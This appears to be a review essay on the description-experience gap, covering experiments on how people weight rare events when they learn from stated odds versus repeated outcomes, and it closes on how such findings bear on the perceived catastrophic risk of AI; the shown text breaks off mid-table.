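# The description-experience gap in judging rare catastrophic risks

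## What the description-experience gap is and how it is measured

The description-experience gap is a systematic difference between the choices people make after reading the odds of risky options and the choices they make after learning about the same options by trial and error. The difference is clearest for rare events. People who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from repeated outcomes tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Feedback leads most of them to behave as if they believed that "it won't happen to me", as Erev puts it in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. Psychologists and economists have studied the gap since the early 2000s, mostly with small money gambles.

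A person must either accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave this choice to students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned about the two options by drawing outcomes from them.

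The first group made a decision from description, because the experimenters told them the possible outcomes and their probabilities before they chose. The second group saw outcomes one at a time without being told the probabilities, which is called a decision from experience. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig treat the two as ends of a continuum, since people often have some of each kind of information.

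Outside the laboratory, one person often knows a risk from a description and another knows it from experience. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents who look up a childhood vaccine read that as many as 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor has the same figures, but also remembers many patients, nearly all of whom had no such reaction. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a patient who finds a figure of 5.4 deaths per 100,000 general anaesthetics and considers calling off the operation, which puzzles an anaesthesiologist with years of practice. These illustrations aren't data, but they make it plausible that two people with the same numbers can disagree about a risk in good faith.

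"Rare" has a broad meaning in this research. Hertwig and colleagues set the limit at a probability of 20% or less per trial and admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. Most of the evidence therefore concerns events that an observer would see within a few dozen trials.

### Three ways of giving people experience

Experimenters usually use a "computerized money machine" to give people experience with the options. The screen has two unmarked buttons, each with a fixed set of outcomes and probabilities. In the running example, one button always yields a loss of 3. The other yields 0 about nine times in ten and a loss of 32 the rest of the time. Participants don't know the outcomes or probabilities at the start. Hertwig and Erev distinguish three versions of the procedure in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*.

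In the sampling paradigm, a person can click either of two buttons, in any order and as often as they like, and see one outcome per click at no cost. When they feel they know enough, they stop and pick one button for a single draw that counts.

In the partial-feedback paradigm, every click wins or loses points from the start, and the screen shows only the outcome of the button the person clicked. The first few clicks are guesses. After that, people can learn more about the gamble only by playing it, so the goal of learning about it competes with the goal of earning points. A person who loses 32 points early on may abandon that button and never find out how rarely the loss occurs.

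The full-feedback paradigm removes this obstacle by also showing, after every click, the outcome of the button that was not chosen. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reports a version with 24 Technion students and 100 rounds. One button always lost 3 points, and the other had a 15% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so both lost 3 points per click on average. After each click, both outcomes stayed on the screen for a second, next to a running total. Every student saw the same sequence, in which the 20-point loss came up exactly 15 times. The students still chose the gamble in 74% of the rounds.

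A comparison group sees the same options with the odds written out, and usually makes one choice without feedback. Comparing this group with a feedback group changes both the source of the information and the number of choices. Comparing it with a sampling group changes only the source, because sampling also ends in a single choice. Hertwig and Erev report results for six problems on which researchers used all four methods, with 20 participants for each method. In all three experience paradigms, people chose as if the rare outcome counted for less than its probability warranted, while in description they chose as if it counted for more.

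### How prospect theory weights a rare loss

The standard account of choices from description is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It describes how people choose between gambles, rather than how they should. In the model, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which replaces the outcome's probability. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices.

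For losses, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this weighting function:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69

Here p is the stated probability, and g sets how far the weight departs from p. When g = 1, the weight equals p. The value 0.69 is the median estimate for 25 graduate students, who made long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts.

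For the 10% chance in the example, p^g is 0.204 and (1 − p)^g is 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives a decision weight of about 0.17, so a described 10% chance counts as if it were a chance of about 17%.

Whether that changes the choice depends on how bad a loss of 32 feels compared with a loss of 3. In the model, a loss of x has a disvalue of x^0.88, so disvalue grows somewhat more slowly than the loss itself. (A further multiplier for losses, 2.25, applies to both options and cancels out.) The disvalue is 21.1 for a loss of 32 and 2.63 for a loss of 3. With the true probability as the weight, the gamble has a disvalue of 0.10 × 21.1 = 2.11, which is less than 2.63, so the person should gamble. With a weight of 0.17, the gamble's disvalue rises to 3.59, so the person should take the sure loss. The preference switches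 at a weight of about 0.125.

Extrapolated to a probability of 0.001, the same formula gives a weight of about 0.008, which is eight times the probability, compared with 1.7 times at 10%. Tversky and Kahneman found that their function fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but they warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. Their data were already uneven at 1%. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, when the average loss is $4. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the equivalent was $3, against an average loss of $2. The formula is therefore not a measurement of how people respond to one-in-a-thousand disasters, let alone rarer ones.

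### The first experiments

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, reported that people who learned only from the results of their earlier choices underweighted small probabilities. They used the partial-feedback paradigm, and in most problems each participant chose 400 times. In the running example, 60% of all choices went to the gamble. Another problem offered a sure gain of 3 or an 80% chance of gaining 4. The gamble received 63% of choices, but only 20% of the people who read the same odds in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study took it. The less weight people give to the rare event in that problem, the 20% chance of getting nothing, the more attractive they find the gamble.

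Not every problem produced a clear preference. The 48 participants split 49 to 51 between a 25% chance of gaining 3 and a 20% chance of gaining 4, according to *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003).

A preference for the gamble in the running example does not by itself prove that people underweight the loss of 32. With the value function above, a person takes the gamble whenever the weight on that loss is below 0.125, so someone who weights it at its true probability of 0.10 would also gamble. So would someone who is generally willing to gamble with losses. Barron and Yechiam point to two other problems from the 2003 study that separate the explanations. In one, people chose between a sure gain of 9 and a 90% chance of gaining 10. In the other, both amounts were losses. If people were simply cautious with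 gains and bold with losses, they would take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. Instead, 56% of choices went to the gamble when the amounts were gains and only 37% when they were losses. Underweighting the 10% chance of ending up with nothing explains both results, since that is the worse outcome of the first gamble and the better outcome of the second.

Hertwig and colleagues then asked whether the cause was experience itself or the long run of repeated choices. They gave 100 students problems drawn from six of those used in 2003. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half used the sampling paradigm, clicking the buttons freely before making one choice per problem. Each student worked through three problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. Students were paid a $4.50 fee plus two cents a point. Those who sampled made few draws, with a median of 15 per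 problem across both buttons combined.

| Option A | Option B | Rare event | Chose A from description | Chose A from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of gaining 4 | Sure gain of 3 | Gaining nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of gaining 4 | 25% chance of gaining 3 | Gaining 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
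| 10% chance of gaining 32 | Sure gain of 3 | Gaining 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of gaining 32 | 25% chance of gaining 3 | Gaining 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

Option A has the higher average payoff in every row, so students who chose by calculating averages would always have picked it, but neither group did. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference was in the direction expected if people give too little weight to rare outcomes when they learn from experience, although the difference in the second row was too small to be statistically reliable. Across the six problems, the choices of the students who sampled had a correlation of 0.93 with the 2003 results. These students made only one choice that counted in each problem, so repetition could not have caused the underweighting.

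The individual percentages are less secure than the overall pattern because each cell had only 25 students, so 64% means 16 people. The description group also did not always behave as prospect theory predicts. Only 48% of them chose a 10% chance of gaining 32 over a sure 3, whereas Wulff and colleagues note that majorities in earlier studies chose that kind of gamble.

### How large the gap is

Measuring the gap across many studies requires a scoring rule, because two groups can differ in either direction. The usual rule depends on whether the rare event is welcome or unwelcome. If it is unwelcome, such as losing 32, a gap is counted when more people choose the option containing it from experience than from description. In the running example, the figures are 72% and 36%, so the gap is 36 percentage points. The rule is reversed for a welcome rare event. A second method counts how many choices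 in each group are correctly predicted by prospect theory with its 1992 parameters. If the theory predicts choices from experience less accurately, the difference is the gap.

Wulff and colleagues collected 80 data sets that used the sampling paradigm, containing about 45,000 decisions from experience and 31,000 from description. They estimated the gap from the studies that had both kinds of decision and let participants choose when to stop sampling. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points by the first method and 13.4 by the second. The gap was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets by the first method and 29 of 35 by the second.

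These averages conceal a large difference between kinds of problem. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the breakdown from the same meta-analysis:

| Choices in the sampling paradigm | Average gap |
|---|---|
| A risky option against a safe one | 18.7 percentage points |
| Two risky options | 7 percentage points |
| Rare event with a probability of 5% or less | 13.3 percentage points |

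Partial-feedback studies produced similar figures, 22.7 points with a safe option and 7.9 without one. The gap is real, but the original 36-point gap was about twice what later work found for choices with a safe option, and five times what it found for choices without one. Only 28% of the choices that Wulff and colleagues analysed offered a safe option, which lowers the overall average. When one option was safe, the gap grew as the event became rarer. When both options were risky, rarity made little difference, and the gap almost disappeared under the first scoring method.

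### What "underweighting" means

Underweighting and overweighting describe how people choose. People underweight a 10% risk when they choose as if it were smaller than 10%. When asked for the probability, the same people can still give an accurate estimate, or one that is too high.

Hertwig and Wulff stress that the standard of comparison is the true probability, not the frequency a person happened to see. Suppose someone draws seven times from the risky button in the example. The chance of never seeing the loss of 32 is 0.9^7, or about 48%. If that person sees no loss and then takes the gamble, the choice counts as underweighting, even though it fits everything they observed. Small samples like this are one cause of the gap, but not the only one.

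A gap can exist even if people don't underweight rare events, meaning give them less weight than their true probabilities justify. Rare events only have to count for less in choices from experience than in choices from description. Barron and Ursino cite a 2011 study by Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv, who estimated weighting functions for both kinds of decision. They found a gap for gains but no underweighting from experience.

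All of these experiments used small monetary losses that students would eventually encounter if they kept clicking. Hertwig and Wulff extend the distinction to larger dangers. They begin with a visitor to Seoul who woke to news of a North Korean missile test and found nobody alarmed at the hotel's packed breakfast buffet. North Korea had carried out 147 such tests between 1984 and March 2020. Yet South Koreans reacted to COVID-19 faster than people in most other countries, which many observers attributed to a frightening outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. These anecdotes have other possible explanations, but they fit the idea that people's past experience shapes how they respond to a warning.

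Some catastrophes have never happened, so people can learn about the harm only from descriptions, while in their daily experience it never occurs. People who use AI systems and also hear warnings about them are in roughly this position. This raises the questions of whether many uneventful interactions with AI systems lower the catastrophic risk that people perceive in AI and, if so, whether described scenarios and warnings can offset that effect.

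## Why rare events count for little in choices from experience

People may act as if a rare loss won't happen because they have never seen it, or because they have seen it many times but think of only a few harmless occasions when choosing. More observation would help only in the first case. Researchers have also suggested that people rely too much on the latest outcomes, and that experience leaves them less certain of the odds than a written probability does. Each of these explanations is consistent with preferring a 10% chance of losing 32 to a sure loss of 3, so experimenters have to control what people see and what they can remember to tell the explanations apart.

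### Harms that never turn up

If a harm has probability p on each trial, the chance that it does not occur on a given trial is 1 − p. When the trials are independent, these chances multiply. The chance of never seeing the harm in n trials is therefore:

(1 − p)^n

If each draw has a 10% chance of a loss, a person who draws five times has a 59% chance of never seeing one, and a person who draws 20 times has a 12% chance. When the probability p of a harm is small, a person needs about 0.69/p trials to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 4.6/p trials to have a 99% chance.

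Hertwig and Wulff consider a doctor who gives children the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Reported rates of fever-related seizures start at about 2 per 10,000 children vaccinated. At that rate, the doctor would have to give 3,466 shots to have an even chance of seeing a seizure, and 23,024 shots to have a 99% chance. At 500 shots a year, that would take about 7 years and 46 years, respectively. After 1,000 shots, 82% of such doctors would have seen no seizures, just as if the vaccine never caused them.

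The formula assumes that trials are independent and that the probability stays constant. Computerised gambles meet these conditions, but many real harms come in clusters. At the same average rate, clustering usually leaves even more people with no experience of the harm.

A small sample can also mislead people who do see the rare event. Among people who draw ten times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, 35% never see the loss, 39% see it once and 26% see it more than once. The average frequency across all of them is still 10%, but more people see the loss too rarely than too often.

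Aydogan and Gao (2020) point out in *Experience and rationality under risk* that this unevenness can create a gap even if everyone treats the frequencies they saw as they would treat written odds. Suppose that everyone draws five times from the gamble with the 32-point loss, and that half never see the loss and half see it once, so the average frequency is 10%. The half who never saw the loss will gamble, while the half who saw it 20% of the time will take the sure loss of 3. People who read that the chance is 10%, and who weight it as prospect theory describes, would all take the sure loss. The share who gamble therefore differs by 50 percentage points between the two groups, even though both weight probabilities in the same way.

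People in sampling experiments take small samples. Wulff and colleagues found that when people could decide when to stop, they drew a median of 20 times across both options, and only 14 times when one option was safe. In 36% of cases, they never saw at least one possible outcome. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases.

One reason for stopping early may be that a small sample makes the choice look easier. In the running example, the decision is close for a person who knows the odds, but someone who has drawn a few times without seeing the loss is comparing 0 with a loss of 3. Wulff and colleagues found that the typical difference between the two options' averages was about 40% of the larger average in people's samples, compared with 19% in the described problems. People who had missed an outcome chose the option with the better observed average 89% of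 the time, while people who had seen every outcome did so 66% of the time.

### Relying on a few remembered outcomes

The students in Barron and Yechiam's full-feedback experiment had seen the loss many times and still mostly chose the gamble, so never having seen the loss can't be the whole explanation. The students may have used only a small part of what they had seen. Hertwig and Wulff describe the same possibility for a doctor who has treated many patients but thinks of just a few when making a decision.

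A simple sample-of-N model makes this idea precise. At each choice, a person recalls a new random set of N past rounds and picks the option that would have paid more on average in those rounds.

If a person recalls three rounds (N = 3) of the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, the chance that none of them contains the loss is 0.9^3, or 73%. In that case the gamble appears to carry no loss, so the person prefers it to a sure loss of 3. If any of the three rounds contains the loss, the average loss is at least 32/3, or about 10.7, and the person takes the sure loss. The person therefore gambles 73% of the time.

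The rate of gambling does not fall as experience accumulates. Someone who has seen 10 losses in 100 rounds and someone who has seen 1,000 losses in 10,000 rounds both remember losses in 10% of rounds, so both gamble 73% of the time. More observation reduces sampling error but not the effect of consulting only three memories. For a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of three would contain no harm 99.7% of the time.

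Recalling more rounds usually leads to better choices. A person who recalls five rounds gambles 59% of the time, compared with 35% for someone who recalls ten. With 11 rounds, the rate rises to 70%, because one loss of 32 over 11 rounds averages 2.9 per round, slightly less than the sure loss of 3. The model's predictions therefore depend on the payoffs as well as the rarity of the event.

The human results in Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, allow a rough check of the model. Horowitz and Plonsky recruited 110 people online and gave each of them one of four tasks, with at least 25 people per task. Each task had 100 rounds, and people saw the outcomes of both options after every choice. The last column of the table shows the model's predictions for N = 3, assuming that people choose at random when the two averages are equal.

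| Option A | Option B | People's choices of B | Prediction for B with N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for certain | 90% chance of gaining 1, 10% chance of losing 10 | 71% | 73% |
| 0 for certain | 90% chance of losing 1, 10% chance of gaining 10 | 28% | 27% |
| 50% chance of gaining 6 | 50% chance of gaining 8, in the same rounds as A | 91% | 94% |
| 50% chance of gaining 6 | 50% chance of gaining 9, in the rounds when A pays nothing | 65% | 50% |

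People mostly chose a gamble that loses points on average in the first task, and mostly refused one that gains points on average in the second. Giving too little weight to the 10% outcome can explain both results, but a general attitude to risk can't.

The last two tasks contain no rare event. In both, option B pays more on average, by 1 point per round in the third task and 1.5 points in the fourth. But B never pays less than A in the third task, while in the fourth it pays less in half the rounds. People chose B much more often in the third task. This would be expected if they compared a few rounds, since B nearly always looks better in a small sample from the third task, while A often looks better in one from the fourth. People who kept accurate averages would soon choose B in both tasks.

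The agreement in the first three rows is close for a model with only one adjustable number, but people did better than the model in the fourth task. With so few people per task, the observed percentages could easily be off by several points. A different process could also produce similar percentages.

### The effect of recent outcomes

Recency means that later outcomes influence a choice more than earlier ones. It would also make people underweight rare events, because the last few outcomes usually don't include one.

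Evidence for recency in the sampling paradigm is mixed. Of 21 earlier analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that later outcomes mattered more, nine found no effect of order and two found that early outcomes mattered more. The researchers then reanalysed the original data by dividing each person's draws into an early and a late part and checking how often the option that did better in each part matched the person's final choice. When people chose when to stop, the better option in the late part matched more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points depending on how the researchers divided the draws. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, there was no reliable difference.

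Forgetting does not easily explain why recency is stronger when people choose when to stop drawing. When experimenters fixed the number of draws, they often required more than people would have chosen to make, so poor memory should have produced more recency in those studies. The decision to stop may itself create the effect. If someone keeps drawing until one option looks clearly better, the last few draws will tend to favour that option, because they persuaded the person to stop. Recent outcomes will then agree with the choice even if the person remembers every draw perfectly. Another possible explanation is that people who can stop at any moment keep updating a running impression of each option, while people with a fixed number of draws wait until the end to judge. Wulff and colleagues found neither explanation fully satisfying.

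In repeated choices with feedback, people's sensitivity to a rare event falls and then rises again, a pattern that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev reported in 2015 and called the wavy recency effect. According to Horowitz and Plonsky's summary, people become less sensitive to the event over the next few rounds and are usually least sensitive about three rounds after it. Their sensitivity then grows and peaks 12 to 15 rounds after the event, as if they thought another one was due. If they simply relied on recent outcomes, they would avoid a gamble most strongly just after a large loss and then gradually return to it. In the 2025 experiment, people were again least sensitive exactly three rounds after the event, whether it was a large loss or a large gain.

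The proposed explanation is that people look for patterns in the order of outcomes. If the last three rounds were a loss followed by two harmless rounds, someone looking for a pattern would recall earlier runs like this one and what came next. With a 10% chance of a loss in each round, such a run occurs about 8% of the time, so after 50 rounds the person has only about four cases to recall. There is a 66% chance that none of them preceded a loss. Searching for patterns therefore leaves even a person with an excellent memory relying on a small sample. The strategy would be good if the order of outcomes helped predict the next one, but in these gambles it doesn't.

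People were also more likely to switch options after a surprise, whichever option they had chosen. In the first task in the table, 33% of those who had just lost 10 points on the gamble switched away from it, compared with 22% of those who had just gained a point. Among people who had chosen the safe option, 58% switched to the gamble after seeing that it would have cost them 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing that it would have earned them 1. Recency alone can't explain why people would be more likely to switch to a gamble after seeing a bad result from it.

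Horowitz and Plonsky ran the experiment mainly to compare people with language-model agents. They gave the same tasks to agents based on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two low-cost models from 2024. Some agents received the full history of outcomes again before each choice, while others had only the earlier messages in the conversation. The agents chose the gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds in the first task and 14% to 49% in the second, so on average they underweighted rare events too.

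The agents' choices from one round to the next were very different from people's. The agents mostly picked whichever option had just paid more. Across the four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and how it received the history, but only 67% of people's. After a rare event, the agents reacted strongly in the next round, but most of the reaction had disappeared one round later. They showed no clear wave, even when they had the full history. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison still shows that two very different processes can produce similar average choices, so averages alone cannot establish why people underweight rare events.

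### When people see the true frequency

The main dispute is about how people choose when their samples match the true odds. In 2006, Fox and Hadar reanalysed the sampling experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies the students had seen. They found that prospect theory's usual weighting function could then explain the overall pattern of choices. If they are right, people treat a 10% frequency in a sample much like a written 10%, and the gap arises because few people's samples contain the rare event 10% of the time.

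Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested this explanation alongside three others. They assigned 198 participants at the University of Nottingham to five groups. Each gamble was a virtual deck of cards in two colours. In gambles with a rare event, one colour paid £16 and the other paid nothing. For each gamble, participants chose five times between the gamble and a sure amount, which the computer raised or lowered after each answer.

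| What participants learned about the deck | What the group helps to test |
|---|---|
| The percentage of each colour, in writing | Comparison group |
| All 40 cards one by one, with a record on screen and a statement that this was the whole deck | Whether the form of the information matters |
| The same, without the record | Memory |
| All 40 cards with the record, but no statement that this was the whole deck | Uncertainty about the odds |
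| Only 18 cards, with the record and no such statement | Sampling error |

Taken together, the four groups that sampled cards made choices consistent with overweighting 9.35 percentage points less often than the group that read the percentages, very close to the 9.7-point average in the meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues. When Cubitt and colleagues compared groups that differed in only one respect, sampling error was the only cause with a statistically significant effect, and only when the rare colour was underrepresented among the 18 cards. The other three factors shifted choices in the expected direction, but these shifts were small enough to be due to chance.

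They then estimated the decision weights behind the choices, allowing for differences in how people valued money. Participants who saw all 40 cards generally overweighted rare events, as did those who read the percentages. When the rare colour was underrepresented in the 18 cards, the estimated weights were close to the true probabilities. The underrepresentation seems to have roughly cancelled the tendency to overweight rare events.

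This is good evidence that sampling error matters most in this kind of task, but weaker evidence that nothing else matters. Each group had only about 40 people, so a moderate effect could easily have missed statistical significance. The gap between participants who read the percentages and those who saw the whole deck without a record was slightly larger than the meta-analytic average, but it was not significant in the comparison of choices. In the analysis of decision weights, the same gap was significant for a 2.5% chance of winning and borderline for 5% and 10%. Cubitt and colleagues accept that memory and attitudes to uncertainty may together add to the gap.

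The experiment also left out some conditions that could make a rare event count for less. Participants knew both possible prizes before they chose, so they all knew the rare outcome existed, and none of the gambles involved a loss.

Other researchers have found a gap after reducing or removing sampling error. Some required people to draw 100 times, and others arranged the outcomes so that the observed frequencies matched the true probabilities. Wulff and colleagues calculate an average remaining gap of 14.8 percentage points across such studies, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. This average isn't directly comparable with the overall gap of 9.7 points, because most choices in studies with a fixed number of draws offered a safe option, and the usual gap for that kind of choice is 18.7 points.

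One of the methods, yoking, can make the gap look too small. Each person in the description group reads the frequencies that someone in the sampling group saw. If the sampler never saw a rare prize of 32, the matched reader must choose between 0 for certain and 3 for certain. Both people will choose 3, even if people generally respond differently to descriptions and experience. The two yoked studies in the review found gaps of 4.8 and 10 points.

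Wulff and colleagues avoided this problem by searching their data for people whose samples happened to be accurate. In 3,681 cases, about 9% of the total, the observed frequency was within a tenth of the true probability (between 9% and 11% for a true probability of 10%). Six choice problems had enough of these cases to examine separately, and five showed a gap in the usual direction. But those six problems supplied only 690 cases. Who got an accurate sample also depended on chance and on when people decided to stop, so people with accurate samples may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they searched.

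Aydogan and Gao ensured that everyone had an accurate sample. They used urns of 20 balls, each marked with an amount of money. One group of students in Rotterdam read what the urns contained. The other had to draw every ball, one at a time and without replacement, before choosing, and could take notes. The researchers had already measured how much each student valued different amounts of money, so they could set a sure amount that the student would find exactly as attractive as the gamble if they weighted probabilities accurately. Each choice therefore showed whether the student was overweighting or underweighting the chance of the better prize.

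Students who drew the balls overweighted rare outcomes less than students who read the contents, and this overall difference was statistically reliable. But the researchers found no convincing evidence that drawing the balls reversed the usual pattern and led students to underweight rare outcomes. Students who read the contents tended to overweight a 5% chance of the better prize, while those who drew the balls showed no clear bias. At 10%, the evidence leaned towards overweighting by students who read the contents and underweighting by those who drew the balls.

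With the average parameters that Aydogan and Gao estimated, a 5% chance of the better prize counts as about 10% after reading a description and 5% after sampling. But a 5% chance of the worse prize counts as about 41% after reading and 33% after sampling, so experience reduced the weight on the bad outcome but left it far above 5%. The worse prize was still a gain, so these figures may not apply to real losses. The difference between the two groups' parameters was also uncertain.

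Most of these findings fit together if people tend to overweight rare events and experience reduces that tendency. Sampling error reduces it further and can hide it completely. The feedback experiments are harder to explain this way. In Horowitz and Plonsky's first two tasks, people saw the outcomes of both options every time, yet they preferred the worse gamble and rejected the better one. They gave rare events less weight than the outcomes they saw justified. They made many choices in a row with no record to consult, so they had more opportunity to rely on a few remembered outcomes or look for patterns. Whether experience leads to underweighting or only to less overweighting therefore seems to depend on how people get and use their experience.

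### Being less certain of the odds

Even a person whose sample matches the true odds knows less than someone who has read those odds, because a frequency of 1 in 10 in a sample is compatible with many underlying probabilities. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, argue that this difference in knowledge explains part of the gap.

In their example, a manager can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that will earn either $12 million or nothing. She has seen five other companies launch the new product, and one succeeded. Launching is better on average if the chance of success is above 2/12, or 16.7%. If she considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before seeing these launches, there is now a 26% probability that the true rate is below 16.7% and she should keep the old product. If she had seen ten successes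 in 50 launches, the probability would be 22%. A manager who is reliably told that the success rate is 20% knows that launching is better on average.

In the running example, the gamble with a loss of 32 is better than a sure loss of 3 if the chance of losing is below 9.4%. Someone who has seen one loss in ten draws has an accurate sample, but under the same starting assumption there is still a 28% probability that the gamble is better. Some people in that position may therefore gamble when they would have taken the sure loss after reading that the chance was 10%.

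Doubt about the odds does not in itself justify giving rare events less weight. With the manager's starting assumption, her average estimate of the success rate after one success in five is 2/7, or 29%. If she cared only about average earnings, she would launch the product, just as she would if she knew the rate was 20%. The argument explains why people who see samples might disagree more than people who are told the odds, but not why they should all lean towards ignoring the rare outcome.

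To test whether uncertainty about the odds explains the gap, Klingebiel and Zhu added a third group to the usual two. This group read a summary of a sample, such as four failures and one success. Its members gave less weight to rare events than people who read the same figures as probabilities, but more than people who drew the outcomes themselves. In these experiments, uncertainty about the odds explains the first difference but not the second, which comes from how people learned about the outcomes.

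People who saw samples were also more likely to choose as if a rare event counted for little when their sample strongly supported that choice, and less likely when it did not. They chose the option with the higher average payoff more often than people who had read the probabilities. Cubitt and colleagues found less support for the role of uncertainty. Participants who saw all 40 cards without knowing this was the whole deck chose much like those who knew, with no statistically significant difference.

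Experience can also leave people unsure which outcomes are possible. Someone who has pressed a button ten times and lost 3 points each time can't be certain that it always takes 3 points. If the other button has already produced two different outcomes, the person may suspect that this one has a second outcome too. Klingebiel and Zhu note that the person may then seem to underweight a real rare event when they are worried about one that does not exist. Studies that told participants all the possible outcomes found little underweighting, and some found overweighting.

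### A gap at even odds

These explanations all deal with events that are unlikely or that people may have missed. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap when neither outcome was rare. Students at the University of Alberta chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 0 or 40 with equal probability. With a second pair of doors, they lost the same amounts instead of gaining them. The same students also made these choices from written descriptions and pie charts, without feedback.

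The 56 students in the analysis gambled more often with losses than with gains when they read descriptions, as prospect theory predicts, but did the opposite when they had learned about the doors from experience. The better outcome of the risky doors came up 51.6% of the time for gains and 50.3% for losses, so sampling error couldn't explain the result.

Recency is also an unlikely explanation, because the two outcomes were equally likely to be among the most recent. A second experiment, with 27 students in the analysis, separated learning from testing and gave no feedback during the test. This also checked whether the excitement of winning or losing points had affected the choices. After learning from experience, the students still gambled more with gains than with losses. In the first experiment, the gap did not shrink as students became more familiar with the odds, so uncertainty is a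 poor explanation. The gap seemed to grow, but that trend was not statistically reliable.

Experience makes people more willing to risk a rare loss of 32, but it made these students less willing to risk a 50% chance of losing 40. Ludvig and Spetch suggest that people may remember the largest gains and losses best. The students had well over 100 trials to form those memories, and it is unclear whether the effect would appear after the 10 or 20 draws typical of sampling experiments.

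## Estimating a risk and acting on it

The experiments so far show how much weight people give a rare event when they choose, but not its judged probability, the likelihood they state when asked. The difference matters for catastrophes because researchers mostly measure worry about them by asking people. For example, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues asked specialists and general forecasters for the probabilities of various threats to humanity in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

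### Overestimating small probabilities

People tend to overestimate rare events when they state a probability. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the actual figure was 0.04%. In another survey they cite, Americans put a smoker's chance of developing lung cancer at 38% on average, when the actual figure was between 6% and 13%.

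People overestimate small chances even when memory hardly matters. In a 1993 experiment, Erev and Wallsten showed participants an icon moving towards a door that kept sliding open and shut, and asked for the chance that it would get through. Participants overestimated small chances of both success and failure. The usual explanation for why people overestimate unusual deaths, that they are easy to remember and so seem common, doesn't account for this result.

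Random error alone could have this effect. Someone whose real impression is 2% can answer at most 2 points too low, but up to 98 points too high. Errors therefore tend to pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale.

Caution is another possible reason. Over 100 trials, an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will occur at most once 99.5% of the time, so the observed frequency will almost always be 0% or ten times the true probability. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) argues that people who know how little they have learned about a rare event may sensibly assign it a higher probability than their data suggest.

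The way a question is asked can also change the answer greatly. When the forecasting study's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. A follow-up survey gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it's unclear which mattered more. Either way, many respondents can't have had a settled number in mind.

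### Asking and observing the same people

In 1998, Fox and Tversky proposed a two-stage model of choice, in which a person first judges how likely an event is and then weights that judgement as prospect theory describes. In this model, people who overestimate the chance of a rare loss should be especially keen to avoid it.

Barron and Yechiam also tested this prediction in their full-feedback experiment, where 24 students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. From round 51 on, the students estimated the chance of the 20-point loss in the next round. Their mean estimate was 27%, yet they chose the gamble in 80% of those rounds.

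If the chance were 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average. Prospect theory's 1992 formula converts 27% into a decision weight of about 0.31, and a person should take the sure loss at any weight above about 0.19. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the loss but still chose as if they underweighted it.

Ten of the 15 losses came in the first 50 rounds, so the loss occurred in only 10% of the rounds in which students gave estimates. At that rate, the gamble was the better option, which makes the students' choices less surprising. The low rate also makes their estimates more surprising.

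Two further experiments avoided the problem by drawing outcomes at random for each student. Both lasted 400 rounds. Students gave estimates in the last 200 and were paid for one randomly chosen round. In one version of the first experiment, students chose between a sure loss of 1.3 points and a gamble that lost 3 points 15% of the time and 1 point otherwise. Another version added 4 points to every outcome, turning the losses into gains. In the second experiment, the rare event was a large gain.

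| Rare event, with a true probability of 15% | Students | Mean estimate | Chose the gamble |
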